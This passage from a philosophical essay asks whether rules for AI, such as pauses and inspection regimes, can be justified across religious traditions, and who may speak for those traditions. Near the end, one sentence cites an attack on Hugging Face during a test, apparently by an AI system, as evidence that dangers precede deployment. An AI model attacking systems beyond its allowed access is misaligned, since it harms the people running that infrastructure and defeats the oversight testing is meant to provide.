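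He does want international standards to be less demanding than justice at home. A liberal can think another society unjust and still respect its right to govern itself, and reasonable people disagree about justice. But a society governs itself only if it represents its members' interests in some way, so even these less demanding standards require more than protection from violence.

This is a good answer to the worry about shrinking, but it raises a different one. People who write the independent standard while ignoring what the traditions contain may mistake their own habits of thought for neutral ground, and believers then have to adapt to a text they did not help write. Cohen insists that believers should look for their tradition's "most compelling statement" and not just fit the tradition to the demands of the world, but an outsider would find it hard to tell which they had done.

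Cohen's idea of membership also fits AI badly because it concerns how a society treats its own members. An American company's model may harm people in Kenya, who are not members of American society and have no vote there. Anyone using his standard would have to explain what a society owes to outsiders whom its technology puts at risk.

### Agreeing on the case and not the principle

In a 1995 article about judges, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement, which he called "incompletely theorised". Three judges might all rule that a factory must pay for polluting a river without ever settling which reason for the ruling is correct. One might think the pollution was unfair to the neighbours, another that paying will make factories more careful, and the third might follow an earlier court's ruling.

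Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement resembles an overlapping consensus, but Rawls wanted citizens to agree on general principles of justice, whereas Sunstein's judges avoid general principles because they disagree about them. The judges may not even have a full theory of their own. Avoiding general principles makes agreement much easier to reach, and it lets people who will have to work together again avoid telling each other that their deepest beliefs are wrong.

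Scholars who want Europe, North America and East Asia to cooperate on AI suggest looking for practical norms that people can support from several outlooks, and worrying less about a worldwide list of shared values. Governments have made treaties, including one that bans nuclear weapons, without first agreeing about the foundations of ethics. The 2019 Beijing AI Principles already mention privacy, dignity and freedom, as Western documents do, but people who use the same words may rank privacy and security differently when the two conflict.

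They also warn that some disagreements are only misunderstandings. In its 2017 plan for AI, China aimed to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world". Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told an audience that China had announced it would dominate the industry. A better translation could have done more to prevent this misunderstanding than a theory of justice.

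When parties agree on a decision without discussing their reasons, the agreement gives them little guidance for the next case. Imagine two governments that agree to block the release of an AI model, one because it could help terrorists and the other because it answers questions about the ruling party too freely. The next model is useless to terrorists but answers those questions just as freely. If the governments disagree about blocking it, they have no agreed reasons to appeal to.

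Pak-Hang Wong, who criticised the rights approach to AI, made a related complaint in 2009 about the search for shared norms in information ethics. He thought norms with so many justifications risked becoming too thin to have any moral content. Defenders of such norms reply that they are stronger because they can survive the failure of any one justification. Both sides can be right, since supporters of a ban on releasing dangerous models might all keep supporting it for decades while arguing every year about which models are dangerous.

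### Reasons that nobody can reject

In *The Right to Justification* (2012), the German philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic right not to live under rules that nobody can justify to them. A rule meets his standard if no affected person could reject it with reciprocal and general reasons.

Reciprocity means that people may not claim a right or privilege that they deny to others. It also means that they may not assume everyone shares their values and interests, or base a rule for everyone on a religious truth that others can reasonably doubt. Generality means that the objections of all affected people count, not just those of the powerful or of official spokesmen.

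Under Forst's standard, an objection to a rule has to pass the same test as the rule, so not everyone has a veto. Suppose an AI company objects to a rule requiring safety tests because the tests would lower its profits, but wants its competitors' models tested. Its objection is not reciprocal, so the rule stands. But if rich countries ban everyone else from training large models while continuing to train their own, a poorer country can object that they are claiming a privilege, so the rule fails.

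Forst's standard deals with the earlier example about women. However many religions agreed that men should rule, women could reject that rule on grounds that men would use if the positions were reversed. The standard is also useful for judging authority premises, because someone about to come under another person's power is likely to notice a lack of reciprocity.

Forst's standard is demanding for religious people, however. A Muslim jurist might think that God's command is the real reason to protect life and that any other reason is second-best. Under Forst's standard, the jurist can believe this and act on it, but cannot offer it as the ground for a rule that binds atheists. Forst would say that Muslims benefit from the same restriction when atheists or Christians are in power. The jurist could accept that as a fair arrangement and still feel that the argument leaves out the most important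 reason to protect life.

Both sides can also have good reasons. A patient waiting for a cure could reject a long pause, and people who fear a catastrophe could reject the lack of one. Each asks only for what anyone would want in their place. Forst's standard rules out privilege and special pleading, but like human rights law, it doesn't determine how much weight each claim should get.

Some of those affected can't object at all. Coeckelbergh criticizes AI ethics for focusing mostly on humans when AI also affects animals and ecosystems, and he contrasts this with the Māori view that rivers, forests and people are interconnected. Forst's test depends on people who can give and receive reasons, so a human would have to speak for a river, and people may disagree about what to say on its behalf.

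### Dialogue that may change the parties

Taylor expected people to live together "undisturbed" by their differences of belief, but An-Na'im, who is Muslim, expects them to rethink some of their views. Carnegie Council quotes him recommending "a deliberate strategy of internal discourse and cross-cultural dialogue". Members of a culture first argue among themselves about how to interpret their own sources, and also argue with people from other cultures, whose questions may change the internal debate.

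In an essay on cruel punishments, he applied this to a hard case from his own religion, the amputation of a thief's hand, which the Qur'an prescribes. He thought dialogue could lead Muslims to interpret the conditions so strictly that courts would hardly ever impose it. But he doubted that any amount of dialogue would produce full agreement, because abolishing the punishment as a matter of Islamic law would mean overruling God.

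The philosopher and priest Raimon Panikkar held that no culture is complete, which is a reason to expect that everyone has something to learn. He compared a culture to a window that people look through without noticing it until someone at another window points it out. He saw human rights as one such window on a just society and thought other cultures had their own.

Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro applied similar ideas to information ethics, the study of moral questions about computers and data. In Coeckelbergh's account, Ess thinks cultures share some core values but may put them into practice differently. Capurro draws on Panikkar and stresses that the parties find common ground through dialogue rather than fixing it beforehand. Europeans might therefore start from individual privacy and East Asians from collective harmony, and end with a rule on personal data that neither group would have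 written alone. Coeckelbergh adds an argument from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as a continuing experiment. AI is new and nobody has much experience governing it, so people have to experiment, and they are better off doing so with a wider range of ideas.

Dialogue is not limited to what the parties already share, because they can change their minds. But it has no natural end, and a dangerous AI model might be ready before the participants reach agreement. Coeckelbergh worries that dialogue may never start, because nationalism leads people to see other societies as enemies and war destroys the trust that dialogue needs.

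HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Unforced Consensus and Dialogue* (1997) raises the more basic problem of who the "dialogue partners" should be. Participants at the workshop where Taylor presented his paper agreed that excluding whole social groups would defeat the purpose of the dialogue. Chen would begin with victims and people without power, partly because they know best what abuse is like, but an authoritarian government is unlikely to send them to it.

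Persuasion can also be hard to tell from pressure. A small country may drop its objections to an AI treaty because it has heard a good argument, or because it needs a loan. One test is whether its people would still accept the treaty if the country no longer needed the loan. Rawls would distinguish a consensus from a truce in the same way.

### A bargain for mutual safety

The parties may not need a shared morality. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that without a government, people would live in constant fear of one another. Wanting to stay alive therefore gives each of them enough reason to give up some freedom if the others do the same, even if they don't like or respect one another.

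Coeckelbergh considers using this argument for AI. He suggests that if political leaders are "increasingly deaf to morality", one could tell them that unlimited competition will leave every nation worse off, and propose a global contract with minimal rules. He draws on the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who extended Hobbes's argument from individuals to nations and concluded that there should be a world government. Applied to AI, the argument would support a global authority to oversee AI development.

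The bargain has the advantage of appealing to people whom the other five standards may not reach. A government that doesn't care about Buddhist ethics or Forst's philosophy still doesn't want a foreign AI system to shut down its power stations. Most religious traditions also value peace and survival, so their members would often have a moral reason to accept the bargain.

But a bargain lasts only while it benefits everyone in it. If one country finds a way to protect itself from everyone else's AI, it loses its reason to keep the rules. Hobbes's answer is a ruler strong enough to punish any country that breaks them. Sætra's world government could do this, but many people would fear such a government at least as much as AI, and would want to know who controls it.

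The terms of a bargain also depend on what each party can threaten or offer. The United States and China could each do the other great harm, so each has a reason to make concessions. A country with no AI industry and little money has almost nothing to bargain with, however badly AI might affect its people. Future generations have nothing to bargain with, so they would benefit from a deal between the great powers only by luck.

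Coeckelbergh suggests combining moral and self-interested arguments. This seems right as political advice, but the two remain different kinds of reason. An offer can be unfair even when it would be dangerous to refuse, as with a demand for protection money.

### Where the standards come from

The critics who call human rights Western could say the same about these standards. Rawls, Cohen and Sunstein are American, Taylor is Canadian, Forst is German and Hobbes was English. An-Na'im is from Sudan and Panikkar had an Indian father, but both made their careers largely in Western universities. At Taylor's workshop, the political scientist Donald Emmerson pointed out that even the idea of an "unforced" consensus comes from a liberal democratic setting. In an authoritarian state, people would have little freedom to reach one.

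This leads to a regress:

1. A rule for people of different traditions needs a standard of justification that they all have reason to accept.
2. Every standard comes from some particular tradition.
3. So people from other traditions can ask for a justification of the standard, which requires a second standard.
4. The second standard also comes from some tradition, so they can ask again, and so on for ever.

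One reply, familiar from the debate about human rights, is that rejecting an idea because of its origin is a mistake, which Chen calls the genetic fallacy. But critics don't need to mention a standard's origin to ask why they should accept it, and that is a fair question about any standard.

Forst's better reply is that people who complain that the West is imposing its morality on them are objecting to being made to live by rules without reasons they can accept. They therefore already believe that people are owed such reasons, and they can't consistently use that belief to criticize the West while dismissing it as Western. Forst adds that the demand for reasons is not a foreign import, because people in every kind of society have asked their rulers to justify what they do. Even when a government says that such questions are alien to its culture, the people asking them usually belong to that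 culture.

The reply doesn't work against someone who sees nothing wrong with imposing rules by force. A conqueror who believes that strength gives him the right to rule is not contradicting himself. But he can't complain about colonialism, because the colonial powers were strong. The regress is meant as an objection to imposing one culture's values on another, and anyone who makes that objection must accept that imposition needs a justification.

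A standard can also be judged by whether it passes its own test. Unforced overlapping consensus can do so at least in part, because several traditions support the idea that people should not be forced to agree. The Thai reformers found support for it in *ahimsa*, the Catholic Church found it in human dignity, and Cohen quotes the Qur'an's principle that there should be "no compulsion in religion". Using the standard to justify itself is circular, but every chain of reasons eventually goes in a circle, stops at an assumption or continues forever. An objection on these grounds would apply equally to Confucian and Islamic ethics.

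These replies support the claim that people are owed reasons for the rules they live under, but they don't show that those reasons must come from each person's own tradition, as Taylor holds, or that they must be reciprocal, as Forst holds.

### One rule under six standards

An invented rule shows how much depends on the choice:

*No company may release a new advanced AI system until inspectors have checked that it does not help people to make biological weapons. The United States and China appoint all the inspectors.*

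If we assume that the danger is real and that inspectors can detect it, the facts are settled. One part of the rule, the inspection, is about what matters, and the other is about who is in charge.

| Standard | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus (Rawls, Taylor) | The inspection probably passes; the appointments probably don't | Many traditions condemn mass killing, but few of their members have a reason to put these two governments in charge |
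| Thin justification (Cohen) | The inspection passes before believers have worked out their own reasons; the appointments are doubtful | Protecting life needs no religious premise, but other societies have a claim to govern themselves |
| Incompletely theorised agreement (Sunstein) | Passes if governments accept it, and only for as long as they agree about actual cases | Nobody has to give a reason |
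| Reasons nobody can reject (Forst) | Fails | Two countries claim a power that they would not grant to others |
| Dialogue (An-Na'im, Panikkar, Ess, Capurro) | No verdict yet | Those affected have not discussed it, and might rewrite it |
| Bargain for safety (Hobbes, Coeckelbergh) | Passes | The two strongest parties both become safer, and the others are better off than with no inspections |

If the second sentence instead had all countries share the appointments equally, the rule would have a good chance of meeting Forst's standard. But the United States and China, whose cooperation it needs most, might refuse to let other countries inspect their companies. The fairer rule could then fail as a bargain, though it would be no less justified.

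The two parts of the rule also need different standards. A Buddhist may support the inspection out of compassion and a Catholic because human life is sacred. This difference does no harm, since neither gains power over the other, and having two reasons may make the rule last longer. An overlapping consensus is therefore a reasonable standard for value premises, as long as it includes Cohen's point that believers can develop their tradition and needn't treat past readings of it as final.

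Taylor's standard isn't enough for authority premises. The Americans and the Chinese might each have excellent reasons, from their own traditions, for appointing the inspectors. But a Nigerian company that has to wait for their permission could reasonably want a reason that the Americans and the Chinese would accept if Nigeria were appointing the inspectors and they had to wait for its permission. Forst's standard, unlike Taylor's, requires such a reason. A tradition's texts can therefore give its followers a justification for inspecting AI systems, but the followers can't use those texts alone to justify appointing themselves as everyone else's inspectors.

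## Deciding who speaks for a tradition

A Buddhist or Islamic verdict on a rule for AI has to come from particular Buddhists or Muslims, and it matters which ones are asked. An argument can be sound whoever makes it, but an internal justification has to use premises and methods that the tradition's own adherents recognise, and outsiders can't know what those are without asking. An organiser who asks only a few professors trained abroad may get an elegant argument that hardly any believer would accept. The test then fails, even if the demand was precise and the standard of justification was good.

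A well-documented consultation of this kind took place in the 1940s, and scholars later cited it as proof of something it had not found.

### UNESCO's survey of 1947–48

In early 1947 the newly founded UNESCO sent people and institutions around the world a memorandum and a questionnaire on the philosophical basis of human rights. Its director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped the answers would help the UN Commission on Human Rights, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, draft an international declaration. Many of the people UNESCO approached were famous, including Gandhi, Jawaharlal Nehru, T. S. Eliot, W. H. Auden, the composer Arnold Schoenberg and Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous.

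A committee of experts under the British historian E. H. Carr considered the replies. One member, the American philosopher Richard McKeon, wrote its report, which UNESCO sent to the Commission in August 1947, while the survey was still going on. He concluded that the members of the United Nations shared the convictions that human rights depend on, although they explained these convictions through different philosophies.

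In 1949 UNESCO published thirty of the replies to its questionnaire as a book. In the introduction, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting at which people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. When someone expressed surprise, they answered that they agreed about the rights provided nobody asked them why. Their answer summarizes the idea Rawls later called an overlapping consensus. But the meeting took place at one of UNESCO's national commissions, so the story is not evidence of what the questionnaire's respondents thought.

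Few people remembered the survey until the late 1990s, when historians rediscovered it. Asian politicians were then attacking human rights as Western, and evidence of worldwide agreement was welcome. In *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale recalls a political theorist telling him at a 2005 workshop in Berlin that the survey had proved that the principles of human rights exist in all the world's cultures. Goodale had never heard of it. He found that almost every reference led back to one book, Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New* (2001), and that Glendon had relied mainly on the 1949 volume. That volume did not make clear how many people UNESCO had asked or how the committee had analysed their answers, so he went to archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston to find out.

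### What Goodale found

The archives held 22 more replies and some refusals. Only 12 per cent of the 57 submissions clearly supported the form and structure of what became the Universal Declaration. Goodale prints seven such essays, six by Americans and one by a Brazilian. McKeon, who wrote the committee's report, was one of the six Americans, so he belonged to a small minority of the people he was reporting on.

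The largest group were communists, socialists and social democrats who challenged the whole idea of human rights. Three of them, including Carr, were members of the committee itself. Others rejected natural rights or put their hopes in science. Gandhi seems to have thought that duties should come first. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer formally because he believed people were "finished with the era of passing general resolutions" about liberty. The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits made the most systematic attack, which the 1949 book does not mention.

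There was little evidence from outside the West. Huxley had asked two Indian scholars, Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar, for essays to broaden the inquiry beyond Europe and the Americas. The later claim that responses "poured in" from around the world rests on those two essays and one by the Chinese philosopher Chung-Shu Lo. According to Goodale, the essays by Kabir and Puntambekar show only that a Muslim or a Hindu can hold a conventional liberal view. Despite their titles, they do not argue that human rights are consistent with the Islamic or Hindu traditions.

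This may be unfair to Puntambekar, who listed ten freedoms and virtues that he traced to the Buddha and to Manu, the legendary Hindu lawgiver. Still, Goodale's distinction matters for any test of this kind. A Muslim's support for a rule doesn't establish that Islam gives Muslims a reason to support it. Even a thousand Muslim signatures wouldn't establish that if the signatories all had other reasons.

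Goodale's findings refute the claim that the survey demonstrated the universality of human rights, but they don't show that human rights lack support in other traditions, because UNESCO barely consulted those traditions. His 12 per cent is also a strict count, since a respondent could believe in human rights and still want a declaration that began with duties. Much of the dissent came from Europeans and North Americans, which casts doubt on the idea that the whole West shares a belief in human rights.

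In *The Myth of Universality* (2018), Goodale treats belief in the survey as a cultural narrative through which people find meaning. The UNESCO Courier (2018), the organisation's magazine, still described "a worldwide survey of a diverse group" of thinkers and leaders.

### The people who drafted the Declaration

The drafting of the Declaration, a separate process, gives defenders of universality better evidence. Diplomats negotiated the text line by line on behalf of their governments, and several from outside the West changed it.

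P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat, was the Commission's vice-chairman. He thought "reason" was too narrow a description of what people have in common, and he proposed adding the Confucian idea of *ren*, roughly a sympathetic awareness of other people. His colleagues translated it as "conscience", and Article 1 now describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience". Chang also opposed basing rights on God or nature. When Brazil's delegation wanted Article 1 to state that people are made in God's image, he replied that China had different traditions and that he was not asking anyone else to endorse them. The drafters did not state a foundation for the rights, so readers can supply their own.

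Charles Malik, a Lebanese philosopher, reported on the Commission's work as its rapporteur and chaired the General Assembly committee that debated the final draft in 1948. He defended individual conscience against the state and the group, and argued for the freedom to change one's religion, which is now in Article 18. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men" in Article 1, and the drafters changed it to "all human beings".

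All this counts against the view that the Declaration is purely Western. It is weaker evidence about traditions, because governments, not religious or philosophical communities, appointed the delegates. Chang represented the Nationalist government, which lost mainland China the year after the Declaration's adoption. Malik was an Orthodox Christian from a mostly Muslim region. Both men had doctorates from American universities.

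In the argument over Article 18, Saudi Arabia's delegate, Jamil Baroody, objected to the freedom to change religion, and his country abstained in the final vote. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended that freedom by quoting the Qur'an. But Baroody was a Christian from Lebanon, and Zafrullah Khan was an Ahmadi, a member of a movement that many Muslims place outside Islam and that Pakistan declared non-Muslim in 1974. Someone who recorded only that one Muslim country objected and another approved would miss the more important fact of who spoke for each.

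### Religious leaders on AI

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reprints the text and lists the first signatories, who were an archbishop, executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. They also called for new forms of regulation, especially for riskier technologies such as facial recognition, but not for a pause. The ethics section opens with the first two articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so it offers no independent argument to readers who doubt human rights.

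Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call in 2023. In July 2024 another sixteen religious leaders, many of them from Asian faiths, signed it in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park. A press release in the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) claimed that the Call was now "representative of most people on the planet", on the grounds that 85 per cent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition and leaders of all the major religions had signed.

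Counting a religion's followers doesn't show that its signatories speak for them. A Hindu shopkeeper who tells a pollster her religion has not authorised anyone to sign a document about algorithms for her. The release also gives the number of new signatories without their names, so it is hard to check whom they could speak for. The Japanese organisers' version lists Confucianism among the faiths represented, although Confucians have no church or clergy in the usual sense.

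The Asian leaders were also endorsing a text that others had finished four years earlier. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) reports that the Academy and the Italian government drafted it with companies including Microsoft and IBM. Ciucci, a Catholic priest who helped coordinate the event, took much the same view as Maritain's ideologues when he explained why the participants had avoided theology. If they discussed it, he joked, "we will never get out of it alive", but they could all sit at the table to do something for humanity.

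The leaders did give a religious reason in a second document, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* (2024). There they ground their commitment in the Golden Rule, that people should not do to others what they do not want done to themselves. Many religions teach some version of this rule, so it is closer to an internal justification than anything in the Rome Call. The leaders infer from it that people should use AI only for good and never to destroy life, which is a much weaker demand than a halt on training.

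In the Rome Declaration of July 2026 (*Humanity at the Threshold*), participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly call on governments, corporations and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared verification and evaluation. They also say that no government should permit fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it.

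Catholic Culture's *Nobel laureates, Catholic prelates adopt Rome Declaration* (2026) describes those who adopted the text as some 200 laureates, AI experts, former heads of state and Catholic prelates. They cite Pope Leo XIV's call for peace and "values shared across religious traditions", but do not derive the slowdown from any tradition's teaching. People can easily mistake the Declaration for a religious statement because the participants met on papal property at Castel Gandolfo and a foundation headed by a cardinal helped to organise the event. An Indian opinion article, ABP Live's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, presents the Declaration as accompanying the Pope's encyclical on AI, as if the Church had issued both.

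The physicist Brian Schmidt, one of the laureates, saw the Pope's reach as an advantage of meeting at the Vatican. Religion Watch's *On/File* quotes him as saying that he might reach a million people, while the Pope can reach two billion. That is a good reason to meet there, but reaching people does not mean they have agreed to anything.

The newest effort is the Faith-AI Covenant, a series of roundtables between religious groups and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organises the roundtables, which aim to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will eventually follow. AP reported that the first took place in New York in 2026 and included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Bahá'í International Community, the Sikh Coalition, the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America and the Mormon church. Further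 meetings are planned for cities including Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

### Checking a spokesperson

The cases suggest several checks. The first is whether adherents themselves treat a person as entitled to speak on this kind of question. Catholics have bishops and a pope whose job is partly to do so. Most traditions have nothing comparable, and some are not even single traditions. In Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, the religious studies scholar Tomoko Masuzawa says that the people who practised Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions until European scholars arrived. Nobody can speak for Hinduism as a pope can for the Catholic Church. An honest report would claim only that the Hindu Temple Society can speak for its own members.

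The anthropologist Webb Keane adds that asking each religion for its moral principles can bias the answer, because it treats religion as a rule book. That suits traditions built around scripture, above all the Abrahamic ones. A ritual specialist may have great authority in a community but no list of principles. An organiser who wants that person's view of AI may have to ask about a particular case, or about what the community would refuse to do.

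Dissent inside the tradition needs recording too. An-Na'im's proposal for debate within a culture assumes that members will disagree, and on a subject as new as advanced AI they almost certainly will. If a consultation reports that every Buddhist present agreed, the most likely explanation is that the organisers chose people who already shared a view. Averaging the answers would also hide the disagreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If half of a tradition's scholars forbid a practice and the other half require it, the average is to mildly permit it, a position none of them holds. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will mix traditions until it "makes sense of none of it".

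Some members of a tradition are rarely asked to speak for it. Of UNESCO's 57 submissions, only one came from a woman, the English prison reformer Margery Fry. The essays on colonised and Indigenous peoples were by Leonard Barnes, a British writer, and A. P. Elkin, an Australian anthropologist, neither of whom belonged to the peoples he wrote about. At Hiroshima, the Vatican's programme opened with speeches by four male religious leaders, and the women it lists spoke as academic, legal or UN experts. The Rome Declaration says that young people must be empowered to deal with AI, but the laureates and former heads of state who adopted it were presumably not young.

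The choice of who speaks for a tradition is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects how far the answers can be trusted. When people gain from a norm, as men did from men's rule over women, their endorsement is weak evidence for it. Mehta's two-word change to Article 1 is a small example of what someone from an overlooked group may notice.

Independence from states and companies matters for the same reason. One of Hiroshima's four convenors, Sheikh Abdallah Bin Bayyah, chairs the official fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates, a state with large ambitions in AI. Another represented the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, a state institution. Both may have been sincere, but their governments had no reason to fear six voluntary principles, so their signatures are weak evidence of what Islam or Judaism would require if more were at stake. A state-salaried cleric's support for a restriction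 his government opposed would be much better evidence. The same caution applies to the proposal in ABP Live that India should convene an interfaith dialogue on AI, since the host would probably choose the participants.

These checks conflict. People with recognised authority are often the ones who keep women and minorities from being heard, and a dissident who is independent of the state may have no following. Probably no spokesperson would pass every check, so it makes more sense to use the checks to limit the conclusions drawn from a consultation. A ruling by a senior cleric is good evidence of official teaching. If women in the same community reject his reasoning, both facts belong in the report, and "Muslims accept the rule" becomes "this council accepts it, and these members dispute its argument". Labels also matter, because "interfaith" can mean as few as two faiths. According to Christian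 Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*, an interfaith declaration on AI signed in Rome in October 2025 involved only Christianity and Judaism.

### Whether the participants can refuse

The last check is whether the people consulted had a real chance to say no. Critics of the recent meetings think those consulted did not, at least on the most important question. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told AP that people in such conversations take it as "a given" that companies will build the systems and discuss only how to make the result good. Baker wants people to ask first whether to build "these things at all". Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, calls the approach to religion a distraction at best.

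Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive and a key partner in the Covenant, says that regulation "can't keep up" and that religious leaders have long experience of looking after people's moral safety. She thinks that most people who build AI want to do it right, and that direct contact lets religious leaders influence them now. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies' interest is partly public relations, but he also sees "an earnest questioning" among some of their staff.

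Shields reasonably defends holding the meetings. Millions of people already talk to chatbots about grief, marriage and God, and somebody has to decide how the chatbots reply. But she doesn't answer Baker. If regulation can't keep up with AI, that is at least as good a reason to slow AI down as to adopt voluntary norms, and a meeting meant to produce norms for companies is a poor place to argue for a slowdown.

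The problem is sharper in the companies' own consultations because the company is the host. Anthropic says it has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but it does not list them. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended one of these meetings and was impressed by how seriously the staff took religion. She says the company first explained its models in simple terms, and the religious participants then responded with questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Her account suggests an open discussion, but the participants were advising a company on its product and had no power to stop it.

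Attendance at such meetings therefore does not show support for building advanced AI, and the resulting principles do not show that participants rejected a pause. A consultation can test support for a pause only if the organisers offer it as an option, let participants amend the text before signing, and publish the refusals along with the signatures. UNESCO met part of this standard in 1947. Several of the people it wrote to declined and explained why, but their letters went unpublished for about seventy years, until Goodale printed them.

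## Catholic and Islamic arguments

Catholics and Muslims both have old, well-documented methods for deriving particular rules from general principles, so their traditions are a good place to start. They differ in who has final authority. A pope can set out Catholic teaching on a new subject in a single letter, as Leo XIV did for AI in May 2026, while Muslim jurists can disagree for centuries, and a believer may usually choose which of them to follow.

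### The Pope's case for regulation

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) applies the Catholic Church's social doctrine to AI. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. The social doctrine is a body of teaching on economics and politics whose modern form dates from Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial workers. Popes work out what a few fixed principles require in new circumstances, much as judges do with a constitution.

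His argument for government regulation runs roughly as follows:

1. God made all human beings in his image, so they have a dignity that they don't have to earn and can't lose.
2. Because of this dignity, society owes everyone the conditions they need to flourish. The Church calls these conditions the common good and holds public authorities responsible for protecting it.
3. God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family. People may own property, but their ownership has to serve that purpose.
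4. These goods now include algorithms, patents, digital platforms and data, and a few companies control much of them.
5. Governments should therefore regulate what the companies do with them.

In paragraph 106 he lists what this takes: "robust legal frameworks", independent oversight, informed users and a political system that does its job.

Treating algorithms as goods meant for everyone is the newest step and the easiest to dispute. Land and water existed before anyone owned them, but an algorithm exists because somebody paid engineers to write it, so its owner seems to have a stronger claim than a landowner. Leo's argument is stronger for data, which he says shouldn't belong to a select few because many people contributed to it. Millions of people also wrote the text on which companies train their models, which gives the public some claim on the models too. That claim doesn't make the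 models common property, and Leo asks only for "adequate forms of sharing and access".

This argument would work for a single country, but in paragraph 64 he extends the common good to relations between countries and calls for "more effective international institutions" that still respect the differences between peoples. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's chief diplomat, has said that no country can cope with AI alone without common international rules, according to 24 Kanal's *Папа Римський назвав ризик ШІ-апокаліпсису одним із головних викликів*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. If Parolin is right, national governments can't protect the common good separately, and Catholic teaching gives Catholics a reason to want an international body that can.

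### Subsidiarity and the technology companies

Subsidiarity is the principle that higher authorities shouldn't take over what families, local communities and associations can do for themselves. Catholics have mostly used it to limit the state. But in paragraph 71 Leo XIV observes that large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level in the digital world, where they decide who gets access to their platforms and what people see there. Subsidiarity, which people often cite against regulation, therefore becomes a reason for it, because someone has to protect everybody else from decisions that companies impose from above.

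Subsidiarity also gives Catholics a reason to support multistakeholder governance. Under this principle, decisions belong as close as possible to the people they affect, because everyone has a calling to help shape society. Leo concludes that states and transnational institutions should give communities, schools, universities and religious bodies a voice in decisions about jobs, data and access to services. He illustrates this with two biblical building projects. The builders of Babel had one language and one plan, and ended up scattered, whereas Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section and listening to their concerns.

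Leo's version demands more than most existing forums provide. In paragraph 109 he objects to letting communities oversee standards only after others have set them. The Vatican's own Rome Call falls short here, since most of the religious leaders who signed it had no part in writing it. He also seems to see companies more as powers that must answer to the public than as partners in making the rules.

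A Catholic could object to a global regulator on the grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be left to the most local body able to make them. The usual reply is that a higher body may step in when lower ones can't do the job. This plausibly justifies global regulation of a model that can attack computers in any country, but not of whether a school in Manila should use AI to mark essays. A global regulator based on Catholic principles would therefore have few powers.

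### Slower adoption or slower development

Reuters' *Pope Leo urges world to 'slow down' on AI* (2026) reports that Leo urged governments to slow the development of AI systems. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* is vaguer, reporting that he had appealed several times to developers and political leaders to slow down and reflect.

In paragraph 106, however, Leo XIV writes that calling for "a slower pace in adopting AI" doesn't mean opposing progress, and he adds the qualification "at times". Hospitals, employers and governments adopt AI when they start using it, and they could all wait five years while companies kept training more capable models. Strictly speaking, he is also defending people who ask for slower adoption, which is a little weaker than asking for it himself.

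Two later paragraphs give Reuters' version more support. In paragraph 107 he wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", though he doesn't specify which things. In paragraph 110 he calls for "disarming" AI, meaning freeing it from a contest for military, economic and intellectual dominance. He describes this contest as a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which is a race to develop AI. But he adds that disarming AI doesn't mean rejecting technology, and he doesn't tell anyone there to stop training models. I think Reuters' version is a fair inference, though it goes beyond his words.

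A Catholic who wants a pause could build on these paragraphs:

1. People should be able to take part in decisions that shape their lives.
2. AI is advancing faster than laws, safeguards and public understanding.
3. When communities can no longer keep up well enough to take part, governments should slow things down.
4. Slower adoption isn't enough, because some dangers arise before anyone adopts a model.
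5. Governments should therefore slow the development of the most capable models until public oversight catches up.

Leo makes every claim in the argument except that slower adoption isn't enough, and he doesn't draw the conclusion that depends on it. July's attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that slower adoption isn't enough, because it happened during a test.

This pause is meant to give communities time to take part in decisions about AI, whereas safety campaigners' open letters usually call for a pause until scientists can show that the next system is safe. Proof of safety wouldn't be enough for Leo, because a safe system could still arrive before anyone outside the companies had any say in it. "A more moral AI is not enough", he writes, if a few people determine its morality. Once communities had taken part properly, this argument would give no reason to continue the pause.

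When he writes in paragraph 126 that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", he is criticising the hope of using technology to leave the human condition behind. The passage doesn't by itself support a permanent ban on superintelligence, since he accepts elsewhere that AI already surpasses people in speed and computing power. A Catholic argument for such a ban would have to show that superintelligence would replace people and couldn't serve them.

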